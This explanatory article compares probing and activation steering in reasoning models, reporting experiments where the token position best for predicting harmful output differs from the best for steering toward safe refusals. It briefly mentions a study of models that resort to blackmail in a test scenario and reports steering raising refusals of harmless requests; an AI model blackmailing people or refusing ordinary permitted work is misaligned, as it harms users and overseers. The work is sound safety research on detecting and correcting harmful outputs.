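# Why the best point for detecting a risk in a language model may not be the best point for changing it

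## What does it mean to detect a risk inside a model, and what does it mean to change it?

Probing and steering are two techniques for working with the internal state of a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. As the model generates text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations or hidden states. In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the answer will be harmful. In steering, the researcher changes the numbers during generation to change the answer. A probe can flag a harmful answer before it is complete, and steering can sometimes turn that answer into a refusal.

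A designer who wants to combine detection and editing has to decide where in the model to do each. Several experiments from 2026 show that editing where the probe works best can fail. In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason in writing before they answer. A few words into one model's reasoning, the effect of an edit had already passed its peak, while predictions of harm were still improving.

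### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. The program that runs the model picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs. Reasoning models work the same way, but before the answer they write a chain of thought, which is working in ordinary language.

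Within each round, every token has its own vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vector starts as a representation of the token alone and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so the vector becomes a running sum of the layers' contributions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same book, call this running sum by its common name, the residual stream. They say typical models have 12 to 96 layers or more; the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 126, with 16,384 numbers in each vector. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into probabilities for the next token. The activation h is the vector for one token at one layer, and a site is a specific choice of layer and token, such as layer 20 at the third token of the answer.

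Attention is the only part of each layer that brings information from earlier tokens into a token's vector. In the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", attention lets the vector for "it" take up information from the vectors for "chicken" and "road". Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and each add their own contribution to the stream. For every token, a head computes a key and a value from the token's vector. At a later token, the head compares that token's query vector with all the earlier keys and adds up the earlier values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match the query most closely. The keys and values of past tokens do not change, so the program keeps them in memory, called the KV cache, instead of recomputing them every round.

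An activation early in an answer can therefore influence later text in two ways. It affects the choice of the next token, which all later text depends on. It also affects the keys and values that higher layers compute for the same token, and later tokens use these directly, whichever next token the model chose. For example, if a researcher edits a vector as it leaves layer 20 of a 32-layer model, the stored keys and values change at layers 21 to 32 but not at layers 1 to 20, and the probabilities for the next token also change. An edit after the last layer changes no keys or values, so it can affect later text only through the choice of the next token.

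### Reading an activation

The simplest tool for reading an activation is a linear probe. It consists of a vector of weights w, as long as h, and its score is the product

w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d.

To find the weights, a researcher runs the model on many labeled texts, records the activation at one site for each text, and fits w so that harmful cases score higher than harmless ones. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) treats a probe as a direction in activation space, so the score measures how far an activation lies along that direction. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear classifier probe as a way to study the layers between a network's input and its output. In its experiments, the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. Alain and Bengio wanted to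 understand networks and spot faults in them, and editing came later.

What a probe detects depends on its labels. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes for Google's Gemini models that flag harmful requests from users, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. Every request in Zhang and colleagues' two test sets was harmful, and their probes had the harder task of predicting which ones the model would answer unsafely. Probes are attractive for both tasks because the model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the small amount needed to run the probe.

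The usual measure of a probe's quality is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Take four answers, two of which turned out harmful:

| Answer | Outcome | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 0.9 |
| B | harmful | 0.4 |
| C | harmless | 0.6 |
| D | harmless | 0.1 |

There are four ways to pair a harmful answer with a harmless one. A scores above both C and D, while B scores above D but below C. The probe orders three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. A perfect probe reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling w, which doubles every score, doesn't change it. But doubling the vector in an edit can change the output a great deal.

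### Changing an activation

Steering adds a vector to an activation while the model is generating:

h → h + αv.

The vector v gives the direction of the addition, and the number α gives its strength. The edit norm is the length of the whole addition. The model's weights stay the same, and the remaining layers process the altered vector. Some methods repeat the addition at every token. Zhang and colleagues apply it once, at an early token, and then let the model write the rest of its reasoning and its answer without further edits. Researchers call this continuation a rollout. A second model grades the finished text. The leverage of a site is how much an edit of a given norm there changes the outcome, such as the share of outputs that the grader marks as safe.

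A common choice for v is the mean difference, which is the average activation of one class minus that of the other. Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful cases have activations (4, 1) and (2, 3), so their average is (3, 2). Two harmless cases have activations (1, 1) and (1, 3), so their average is (1, 2). Subtracting the harmful average from the harmless one gives v = (−2, 0). With α = 1, the edit moves the harmful case (4, 1) to (2, 1), closer to the harmless cases.

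Zhang and colleagues started from a mean difference of this kind. They used 170 pairs of safe and unsafe responses, with the same prompt for both responses in a pair, so that the averages would differ because of the reasoning rather than the topic. They then refined the vector with further training. A trained probe generally points in a somewhat different direction from the mean difference, because its direction also depends on how much the activations vary within each class.

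### Why a good prediction does not settle the effect of an edit

A probe for harmful output estimates

P(harm | h),

the probability that the output will be harmful, given that the model has produced the activation h in the ordinary course of its work. Steering changes

P(harm | do(h + αv)),

the probability of harm when someone sets the activation to h + αv and lets the rest of the computation run. The symbol do(·) belongs to the theory of causation that Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, surveys for researchers in other fields. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, build on Pearl's "ladder of causation", which puts seeing and doing on different rungs.

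A car's fuel gauge illustrates the difference between detecting a problem and changing it. A low needle is a reliable sign that the car will soon stop, but pushing the needle up by hand adds no fuel to the tank. Someone who had only a logbook of needle positions and breakdowns could not learn this, because the needle and the fuel level always moved together while the records were being made.

A model can contain a signal that predicts harm but has no effect on its output. Suppose an activation has two components, h₁ and h₂, which are equal in all the text the model normally processes, and the later layers use only h₁. A probe on h₂ will predict harm exactly as well as a probe on h₁, but only adding to h₁ will change the output. Labelled activations from ordinary text can't show which component the later layers use, however many a researcher collects. The researcher has to edit the components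 and see whether the output changes.

Let F(h) be the probability of harm after someone sets the activation to h, including the effects of the remaining layers and later tokens. Adding a small edit αv to h changes that probability by roughly α∇F(h)·v, where the gradient ∇F(h) lists how sensitive the outcome is to each component of h. Fitting a probe uses only labels and naturally occurring activations. These show how the outcome varies when many components change together, as they do in ordinary text, but not how it responds when one component changes alone.

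Another difficulty with large edits is that h + αv may be unlike any vector the model produces by itself. Later layers can also undo an edit. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports a case where pushing activations along a probe's weights at one layer moved them as intended, but the shift faded within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. The shift lasted to the output only when the researchers pushed at a range of layers.

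Editing an activation can change a model's output even if the activation predicts that output poorly. For example, an activation at the start of an answer may contain few signs of how the text will end, but an edit there can still affect everything that follows.

### Position, layer and direction

Reading and editing each require choosing a token position, a layer and a direction, and the best choice of any of these for reading can differ from the best choice for editing. Zhang and colleagues compared positions among the opening tokens of the chain of thought. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared layers in models that process text, sound and images together. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions along a continuous range between one suited to classification and the mean difference.

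Comparisons between editing sites are fair only if the edits are similar in size, since a longer vector can make a mediocre site look good. Zhang and colleagues gave their edits the same norm in a set of control experiments. Sadeghi and Becker instead kept the edits' side effect constant, measuring it as the change in the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences.

Ten token positions in a 32-layer model give 320 possible sites, each with many possible directions. A single recording of the activations is enough to train probes at all 320, whereas every candidate edit needs freshly generated text and a grader. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a probe sweep takes little compute and an intervention sweep takes a lot. This difference is a strong reason to use probe results to choose where to edit.

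### The head-selection rule of Inference-Time Intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B, an openly available model from Meta, more truthful. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes on the model's activations told true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model gave true answers. The researchers hoped to close this gap by editing the model at the places where the probes did well.

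They paired the questions with true and false answers, ran the model on the resulting 5,918 pairs, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they trained a probe on four fifths of the pairs and measured its accuracy on the rest. Many heads did no better than chance, and the best one, in layer 14, reached 83.3%. They then selected the most accurate heads (48 in their preferred setting) and shifted the output of these heads in a "truthful" direction at every token the model generated. They came to prefer setting this direction by the difference between a head's average outputs for true and false answers, rather than by the probe's weights. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, this raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1%.

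The selection rule had less support than the headline result. In LLaMA-7B, the combined score was 30.5% with no edit, 35.4% after editing all heads and 42.3% after editing only the selected ones. Selecting heads by probe accuracy was clearly better than editing all of them, but the comparison doesn't show whether heads chosen for the effect of editing them would have done better still. Li and colleagues offered the rule only as a possible heuristic.

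Later methods also used detection accuracy to choose where to edit. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, on the reasoning that more accurate probes lead to a better choice of heads. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) chooses layers instead, using the steering vector itself as a classifier and editing only the layers where its F1 score is above 0.7. The F1 score combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. *Stories in Space* steered at layer 9 because probes were close to their best there. By 2026, Wang and colleagues described picking the layer for an edit by probe accuracy as normal practice, based on an assumption that hardly anyone had tested.

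Some evidence supports the shortcut. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranked layers by how well they separated the two classes, then steered only at the top-ranked layer. Across three models and a range of behaviours, this recovered a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer, with 5 steered runs instead of 110. The tests were multiple-choice questions, though, so the model only had to select one option. An answer of hundreds of tokens involves far more computation between the edit and the result.

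## How is the effect of an early edit measured in the text that follows?

Researchers measure an edit's effect on a full answer by having the model write the answer with and without the edit and comparing the finished texts. Zhang and colleagues did this for three open reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with about 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. They used 273 of the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, leaving out those they had used during development, and 450 requests derived from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, which cover 45 kinds of harm. The prompts used to train the steering vector came from the same source as these 450, so the StrongREJECT requests are the better test of whether the edit works on unfamiliar requests.

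### From one edit to a verdict

A measurement on the 8B model goes like this:

1. The model reads a harmful request and begins its reasoning as usual, most often with "Okay, so".
2. At the third token, the researchers add the steering vector once to the activation at layer 20.
3. The model writes the rest of its reasoning and its answer, up to 4,096 tokens.
4. The unedited model writes its own continuation. In most of the experiments, the two runs share their opening tokens and their random seed, the number from which the program derives its random choices.
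5. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labels the reasoning and the answer separately. The output counts as safe only if both parts pass.

An output must also contain a complete chain of thought followed by an answer. If it doesn't, it counts as invalid but stays in the total, which lowers the safe rate. Without this rule, an edit that made the model produce incoherent text could appear to improve safety.

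Over three seeds, the edit raised the 8B model's safe rate from 29.1% to 82.1% on StrongREJECT and from 47.5% to 75.1% on the other set. Invalid outputs were rare in this model. They matter more in the 1.5B model, where a single-seed run on StrongREJECT gave these results:

| 1.5B model | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 8.4% | 75.8% | 15.8% |
| With the edit | 28.6% | 68.1% | 3.3% |

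The safe rate rose by 20 points, but the unsafe rate fell by only 8. The other 12 points match a fall in malformed outputs, so in this model the rise in the safe rate overstates the fall in harmful text.

Leaving failed outputs out of the total causes a different problem, because it can hide faults that appear only under steering. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared sets of three outputs: one steered towards a behaviour, one steered away from it and one not steered. Raj dropped 12 of 288 sets because at least one output was unfinished after 4,096 tokens. In all 12, the unfinished output came from a steered run of the same model, Llama 3.1.

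### The effect as a difference in probabilities

Let Y be 1 if the finished output is safe and 0 otherwise. The effect of adding αv at a site is

Δ = P(Y = 1 | do(h + αv)) − P(Y = 1 | no edit),

averaged over the requests and over all the texts the model might write. Statisticians call such a target quantity an estimand. The researcher estimates each probability by the share of rollouts that turn out safe.

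A single rollout reveals little about the effect of an edit on a particular request, because the model could easily have written something else. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues argue that claims about what causes a model's decisions need many rollouts from the same point. They studied models that resort to blackmail in a test scenario, and generated 100 rollouts for each sentence of the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues generated one rollout per request and seed, which is enough to estimate the average effect over hundreds of requests but not the effect on any particular one.

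The size of Δ also depends on the starting point. A model that is already safe 80% of the time can't gain more than 20 points. One remedy is to divide the gain by the room left for improvement:

Δ / (1 − P(Y = 1 | no edit)).

On StrongREJECT, the edit closed 75% of the gap to a perfect safe rate (53.0 of 70.9 points). On the other set, it closed 53% (27.6 of 52.5 points). The raw gain on StrongREJECT is almost twice as large, but the share of the gap closed is only about 1.4 times as large. This share becomes unreliable when the gap is small, because an error of 3 points in the gain changes the share by 15 percentage points if the gap is 20 points.

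### Why a fixed text hides the effect

Because rollouts are expensive, researchers often look at the model's next-token predictions instead. The usual measure of how far an edit shifts them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL = Σ p₀ ln(p₀ / p₁).

Here p₀ is a token's probability without the edit, p₁ is its probability with the edit, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. KL is zero if the edit changes no probability. As an invented example, suppose that a model can open its answer with only two words:

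| First word | Probability without the edit | Probability with the edit | Chance that the answer ends up safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.9 | 0.3 | 10% |
| Sorry | 0.1 | 0.7 | 95% |

The KL is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. The safe rate rises from 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 95% = 18.5% to 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 95% = 69.5%, a gain of 51 points. But if both words led to safe answers equally often, the KL would still be 0.79 and the safe rate would not change, because KL measures only how much the predictions change, not how safe the resulting answers are.

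Teacher forcing measures an edit's effect further into the text, but the text is chosen in advance. In a single pass, the researcher feeds the model the whole text and records the probability it gives to each actual next token. The standard score is the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, which falls as the token becomes more likely. Zhang and colleagues used teacher forcing to train their steering vector, adjusting it until safe continuations became more likely and unsafe ones less likely.

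To follow the effect of an early edit through later tokens, researchers took 276 stored texts, half safe and half unsafe, and added a vector of length 1 at the third token of the reasoning. They kept all the later tokens fixed. The KL divergence between the predictions with and without the edit was 0.093 for the next token, 0.001 for the one after that, and 0.0002 for the third. From there on, the effect was no stronger than that of edits at neighbouring positions, some of which had almost no effect on finished answers. A researcher who looked only at these later tokens would conclude that the edit had worn off almost at once.

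In free generation, an edit at the same place changed the safe rate by about 50 points. The invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the edit matters only because it makes "Sorry" more likely than "Sure". If the fixed text begins with "Sure", the edited model gives that word a low probability, and the measurement detects this. But the edited and original models then predict every later token from the same preceding text, so their predictions are the same. Teacher forcing misses the edit's benefit because it never lets the edited model continue from "Sorry".

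The comparison has a weakness because the edits differed in strength. The vector had length 1 in the teacher-forced test and 11.2 in the rollouts, and a stronger edit might have a longer-lasting effect. Another experiment removes most of this doubt. Zhang and colleagues made the full-strength edit, forced the model to use the next token from the unedited run, and let it write freely after that. Forcing this one token eliminated the gain on StrongREJECT.

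Next-token scores can help explain why a vector fails, but measuring how much a good one achieves requires rollouts. At the third token, the short edit made the next token of safe texts more likely (the score fell by 0.21) and that of unsafe texts less likely (it rose by 0.10). A vector trained for the fourth token changed the predictions there 26 times as much as random vectors did, but it made both safe and unsafe texts less likely and achieved nothing in rollouts.

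Multiple-choice tests share the limits of next-token scores, because they compare the probabilities of a few given options. Raj found steering vectors that moved a model towards or away from hallucination on such questions. In free answers to 24 prompts, however, the average hallucination score given by a judge model rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 out of 4 whichever way Raj steered. Steering for and against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, also worked in free answers.

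A gain on multiple-choice questions may also have little to do with the intended concept. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a vector from questions with the options A, B and C, then reassigned the letters. The vector pushed the model more towards the old letter than towards the answer that letter had stood for.

### Making two edits comparable

When two edits are matched in length, the length chosen can change the result of the comparison. In their control experiments on the 8B model, Zhang and colleagues used the length of their main vector, 11.2. At that length, the plain mean difference (80.8% safe on StrongREJECT) did about as well as the vector with further training (78.5%). At half the length, the mean difference reached only 36.1%, while a version with a little further training reached 79.6%. Both vectors had reached a ceiling at the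 full length, so a test at that length alone would wrongly suggest that training the vector has no effect.

Vectors of equal length can still disturb a model to very different degrees. In *SteerCheck* (2026), Luo, Liang and Xuan give an approximation for small edits. If c is the strength of an edit along the direction v, the KL on unrelated text is about

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv,

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to a push in each direction. If vᵀFv is four times as large for one direction as for another, equal lengths give it four times the KL, and the researcher has to halve its strength to make the comparison fair. For a behaviour score s with gradient ∇s, the effect at a given κ is then about

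Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv).

A direction does well on this measure if it changes the target behaviour a lot for the amount of disturbance it causes elsewhere.

Sadeghi and Becker measured side effects with a KL of this kind, averaged over 200 sentences from Wikipedia. They tried six strengths for each direction and estimated the steering effect at the strength where the KL reached a small fixed value. The length of the edit would have been a poor substitute for the KL, because an edit one tenth as long as the activation disturbed Google's Gemma about 100 times as much as the other two models. But this KL covers only the next token of neutral text, so two edits with the same KL may still disrupt a long answer to different degrees. Luo and colleagues averaged over 16 tokens, which is still far short of a full answer.

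A random vector of the same size gives another baseline. The unedited outcome is not sufficient on its own, because random vectors can also change the outcome. If a random vector changes it as much as the edit does, the edit's effect comes from disturbing the model rather than from the concept. In a story-writing experiment in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random vector lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 points at one strength and by 7.8 at twice that strength. The vectors built from a probe had much larger effects, with outcomes 18 to 34 points away from the random vector's.

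Raj made the broadest comparison, covering 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength. For each combination, Raj drew 20 random vectors of the same length as the real one, and others that produced the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended option by 12 percentage points on average, and the random ones hardly changed it.

Random vectors are a weak baseline, though, because in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the steering vector. Luo and colleagues therefore also built shuffled vectors from the real data, swapping the positive and negative examples in a random selection of pairs. Their real vector, which was meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, outperformed all 320 random vectors. Four of the 320 shuffled vectors outperformed it, enough for it to miss the significance threshold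 set in advance. All four pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector, because shuffling had left much of the original direction intact. The shuffled test is therefore stricter, but a narrow failure on it is hard to interpret.

Zhang and colleagues tested random vectors only with teacher forcing, where the learned vector's KL was 196 times that of the random vectors, and never in rollouts. They did have a partial substitute, the unsuccessful vector for the fourth token. Rescaled to length 11.2 and added at the third token, it lowered the StrongREJECT safe rate by 1.1 points. So the length of the edit alone doesn't explain the 50-point gain, although one failed vector isn't enough to establish how random vectors would behave in general.

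### How much could be chance

Suppose that a single run on 273 requests gives 29% safe outputs without the edit and 82% with it. If the two sets of outputs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.29 × 0.71 / 273 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 273) ≈ 0.036,

or 3.6 points. The 95% interval for the gain of 53 points runs from about 46 to 60, so chance is not a serious explanation. For an edit that leaves the safe rate near 29%, the standard error is 3.9 points. A completely useless edit would then show a gain or loss of more than 7.6 points in about one run out of twenty, and a gain of 3 or 4 points in a single run means very little.

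The separate runs in REACT vary about as much as this calculation suggests. In one experiment on the 8B model, the edit at the third token gained 47.6, 46.5 and 54.9 points with three different seeds. An edit two tokens later, with a vector trained for that position, changed the result by −5.1, −1.8 and +1.5 points. Someone who saw only the first run might conclude that the later edit does harm.

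Both runs use the same requests, so the researcher can compare them request by request. Let b be the share of requests that change from unsafe to safe and c the share that change from safe to unsafe. The gain is b − c, and its standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n),

where n is the number of requests. For a gain of 53 points, pairing helps only a little: even if no request became unsafe, the standard error would fall from 3.6 to 3.0 points. For small gains it can help a lot. If 5% of the requests improve and 2% get worse, the gain is 3 points and the standard error is 1.6, less than half the unpaired figure.

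Sharing the random seed can make the pairs more alike. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, worked this out for comparisons between two models. With R₁ and R₂ as the two scores,

Var(R₁ − R₂ with shared randomness) = Var(R₁ − R₂ with separate randomness) − 2 Cov(R₁, R₂),

where the covariance is taken under shared randomness. The expected difference stays the same. If the two models tend to succeed and fail together under the same random numbers, the estimate becomes more precise, and in some of their tests they needed up to 75% fewer samples. An early edit probably gains less from this, because once the two texts diverge, the same random numbers apply to different choices.

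If the program restarts a shared seed for every request, all the requests receive the same random numbers and their outputs are not fully independent. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), this made the proportions of A, B, C and D answers vary far more between runs than chance would explain, but did not have this effect on the number of correct answers.

More seeds average out random variation between rollouts, but they add no new requests. Three seeds give 819 outputs from the same 273 requests, and treating these as 819 independent cases would make the result look too certain. Zhang and colleagues accounted for this when they compared their two vectors at half length, by repeatedly drawing a random sample of requests, keeping all the outputs for each request together, and recalculating the difference. The trained vector's 43.5-point advantage had a 95% interval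 of 39.1 to 47.9. For most of their other results, they report only the standard deviation across three seeds, which measures how much the runs differ, not how well the result would hold for other requests.

### What a safe verdict counts

All these calculations depend on the judge's labels being correct. Suppose a judge passes 95% of safe outputs and 10% of harmful ones. If these rates are the same with and without the edit, a true gain of 50 percentage points is measured as (0.95 − 0.10) × 50 = 42.5 points. Errors of this kind make an edit look weaker than it is. Errors that depend on the edit are more dangerous, for example if the judge passes any text that opens with an apology, whatever comes next.

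Zhang and colleagues compared Llama Guard with one human annotator, who labelled 100 pairs of outputs from each test set, and with another language model that scored the outputs on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Test set | Llama Guard, safe | Human annotator, safe | Second judge, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 29% → 82% | 33% → 87% | 21 → 82 |
| SORRY-Bench-derived | 47% → 75% | 41% → 63% | 38 → 61 |

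Llama Guard, the second judge and the human annotator all measured a large improvement on StrongREJECT. On the second set, Llama Guard measured an improvement of 27 points, while the annotator and the second judge both measured about 22, which is probably closer to the truth. A single annotator provides only a limited check, and automatic judges can be much less accurate than these. When Luo and colleagues tested their judge against human ratings of free-form answers, its F1 score, averaged over the categories, was only 0.56, and they stopped using it to draw conclusions.

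A refusal also counts as safe. In a single-seed test on StrongREJECT, the edit raised the share of refusals from 45% to 85%. Much of the gain therefore comes from the model declining to answer. Refusing is a good response to a harmful request, but a model that refused everything would score 100%.

A researcher therefore has to run the same edit on harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues used 500 ordinary instructions, such as requests to explain or rewrite something. When they applied the edit to all of them, refusals rose from 5.3% to 10.7%, and the average usefulness score fell from 92.0 to 87.4 out of 100. They later avoided most of these side effects by adding a gate.

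In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) use a score that penalizes steering that makes the answer worse. A judge model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, instruction-following and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any one of them is zero. They chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half, so that a strength that scored well on the first half by chance would gain no advantage.

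## At which point in the generated text is the risk easiest to predict, and at which does an edit do most?

In the 8B model that Zhang and colleagues studied, a single edit has the most effect at the second and third tokens of the reasoning, but a probe predicts harm at least as well at the fifth token as at the third. They number the tokens from zero, so t₀ is the first token and t₈ is the ninth. The model starts most chains of thought with the same words ("Okay, so I'm"), so a given position in the opening usually holds the same word whatever the request.

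### Both curves for one model

Zhang and colleagues used probes to predict harm from the activation at a single position in unedited runs. For the edits, they added one steering vector, trained at t₂, at each of nine positions in turn, keeping the layer and length the same. The gains below are percentage-point increases in the share of safe outputs, averaged over three seeds. The second set is derived from SORRY-Bench.

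| Position | Usual token | AUROC, StrongREJECT | Gain, StrongREJECT | AUROC, second set | Gain, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | | 0.648 | | 0.659 | |
| t₀ | Okay | | +7.8 | | +3.9 |
| t₁ | , | | +55.2 | | +29.0 |
| t₂ | so | 0.714 | +49.5 | 0.676 | +26.2 |
| t₃ | I | | +45.4 | | +27.0 |
| t₄ | 'm | 0.750 | +27.5 | 0.675 | +18.2 |
| t₅ | | | +39.0 | | +17.4 |
| t₆ | | | +8.3 | | +7.6 |
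| t₇ | | | +10.9 | | +7.4 |
| t₈ | | | +12.2 | | +10.8 |

A designer who chose the editing site by AUROC on StrongREJECT would pick t₄ and get half the gain available at t₁.

The evidence that edits become less effective later in the text is stronger than the evidence that the risk becomes easier to predict. With 272 requests, about 29% of which end in safe outputs, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. The difference of 0.036 between t₂ and t₄ could therefore be chance, although the difference of 0.10 between the prompt and t₄ is less likely to be. On the second test set, the probes do equally well at t₂ and t₄. The risk therefore seems at least as easy to predict at t₄ as at t₂, while the gain from an edit falls by 22 points on one test set and 8 on the other.

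The probes are also only moderately good. Giving the probe the prompt's activation as well as the one at t₄ didn't help on StrongREJECT (0.747) and helped slightly on the second set (0.699).

### Why separately trained directions mislead

A more obvious way to compare positions is to train a new vector at each one. Zhang and colleagues did this first, for all three of their models, with these gains on StrongREJECT:

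| Position | 1.5B | 7B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₀ | −0.2 | +9.3 | +6.4 |
| t₁ | +12.0 | +14.3 | +40.9 |
| t₂ | +17.8 | +38.7 | +49.7 |
| t₃ | +12.5 | +36.9 | 0.0 |
| t₄ | +4.6 | +11.6 | −1.8 |

On the second set the gains are mostly smaller, but the positions rank in the same order in every model.

The last column suggests that the 8B model's leverage disappears between the third and fourth tokens. To check this, they swapped the vectors trained at t₂ and t₃, after scaling both to the same length:

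| Vector trained at | Gain when added at t₂ | Gain when added at t₃ |
|---|---|---|
| t₂ | +49.5 | +45.4 |
| t₃ | −1.1 | −2.3 |

The t₂ vector works at both positions, and the t₃ vector works at neither. So the model is still easy to steer at t₃, and the zero in the first sweep came from a bad vector. That vector wasn't too short, since before scaling it was longer than the t₂ vector (12.5 against 11.2).

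Training at t₃ also gives results that vary more from run to run. Three fresh training runs at t₂ produced vectors that gained 49.6, 48.7 and 49.2 points, while three runs at t₃ gained 28.6, −0.5 and 6.4 points. A researcher who trained only once at t₃ could have concluded that the position was useless or fairly good, depending on the run.

The general problem is that leverage refers to the best available edit, and an experiment tests only the edits that someone has found. Let G(s, v) be the gain from adding the vector v at site s. The leverage of the site for edits of length b is

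L(s) = max G(s, v) over all v with ‖v‖ = b,

so any particular vector gives only a lower bound. For t₃, the locally trained vector gives a bound near zero and the vector from t₂ gives a bound of 45 points. The higher bound is the informative one.

The same caution applies to the low gains from t₆ to t₈, because they were measured with the t₂ vector and nobody trained vectors for those positions. The t₂ vector may suit the first few tokens better. At t₁ it did better than the vector trained there (55.2 points against 40.9), though the t₁ vector was slightly shorter. A different vector might do much more at t₇ than 10.9 points, and ruling this out would take several training runs at each late position.

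The only results for the 1.5B and 7B models come from the separately trained vectors. As in the 8B model, t₂ is the best of the five positions and t₀ is poor or close to it. The decline at t₄ could be due to edits having less influence there, failed training, or both.

### Leverage does not fall smoothly

In the 8B model, the first token is one of the worst places to edit. The vector trained there gained 6.4 points, while the one trained at t₂ gained 7.8. The amount of text still to come therefore can't be the only thing that determines how much an edit does, because the first token would then be the best place for it.

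An edit just before the reasoning begins can still have a large effect. In a single-seed test, Zhang and colleagues trained a vector for the boundary between the prompt and the reasoning, and the safe rate on StrongREJECT rose from 28.9% to 78.0%. The result depended heavily on where the training started, since the rate rose only to 59.3% when they started from the mean difference instead of from zero. Edits therefore have a large effect at the end of the prompt, apparently a small one at the first token, and a large one again at the second.

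The gain on StrongREJECT is also irregular at t₅, where it is 11 points higher than at t₄. The second set has no such rebound, so the rebound may be specific to StrongREJECT's requests. On both sets, the gain falls by more than half between t₅ and t₆.

Sudden changes of this kind also occur without edits. *Forking Fast* (2026) studies how a model's likely final answer changes as it writes, by regenerating the text many times from successive points. It treats the mix of answers as stable over long stretches, with abrupt shifts at "forking points" that are sometimes a single token. If edits work by changing what happens at these points, their effect need not decline evenly the later they are made.

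The best position also depends on the opening words. Zhang and colleagues forced the 8B model to begin its reasoning with a neutral phrase, then added the usual vector at each of the next nine positions:

| Opening | Safe without edit | Safe with edit at best position | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 28.2% | 83.4% | t₁, second token |
| "First," | 64.2% | 76.4% | t₅, fourth token after the phrase |
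| "Initially," | 65.5% | 80.3% | t₅, fourth token after the phrase |
| "First, let me think." | 78.3% | 85.8% | t₉, fourth token after the phrase |

When made one token before the best position, the edit gained less than 4 points after any of these phrases. A rule such as "edit the third token" would therefore fail on a model that starts its reasoning differently. The phrases alone made the model much safer, and "First, let me think." gave most of the safety gain that the edit gave with the model's own opening. The edit closed 77% of the gap to a perfect safe rate with the model's own opening, but only 34% to 43% after the forced phrases.

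### The best position for a probe depends on the label

A risk can be easiest to predict early in the opening. For their gate, Zhang and colleagues trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. On the 180 requests they used to tune the gate, the AUROC for the 8B model was 0.956 at t₀, 0.998 at t₁, 0.997 at t₂, 0.978 at t₃ and 0.799 at t₄. Prediction was best at t₁ and t₂, which is also where the edit is made.

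Between t₂ and t₄, the performance of the two types of probe thus changes in opposite directions, at least on StrongREJECT. *SafeSwitch* (2025), which uses probes to decide when a model should switch to refusing, reports the same pattern. When the model wrote a few tokens first, the probe for whether it would comply improved, but the probe for whether the request was unsafe got much worse. This is likely because the request is already complete when the model starts writing, while each new token adds evidence about the response.

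A high AUROC still doesn't guarantee leverage. At t₀ the probe for harmful requests reaches 0.956, and the edit there gains only 8 points.

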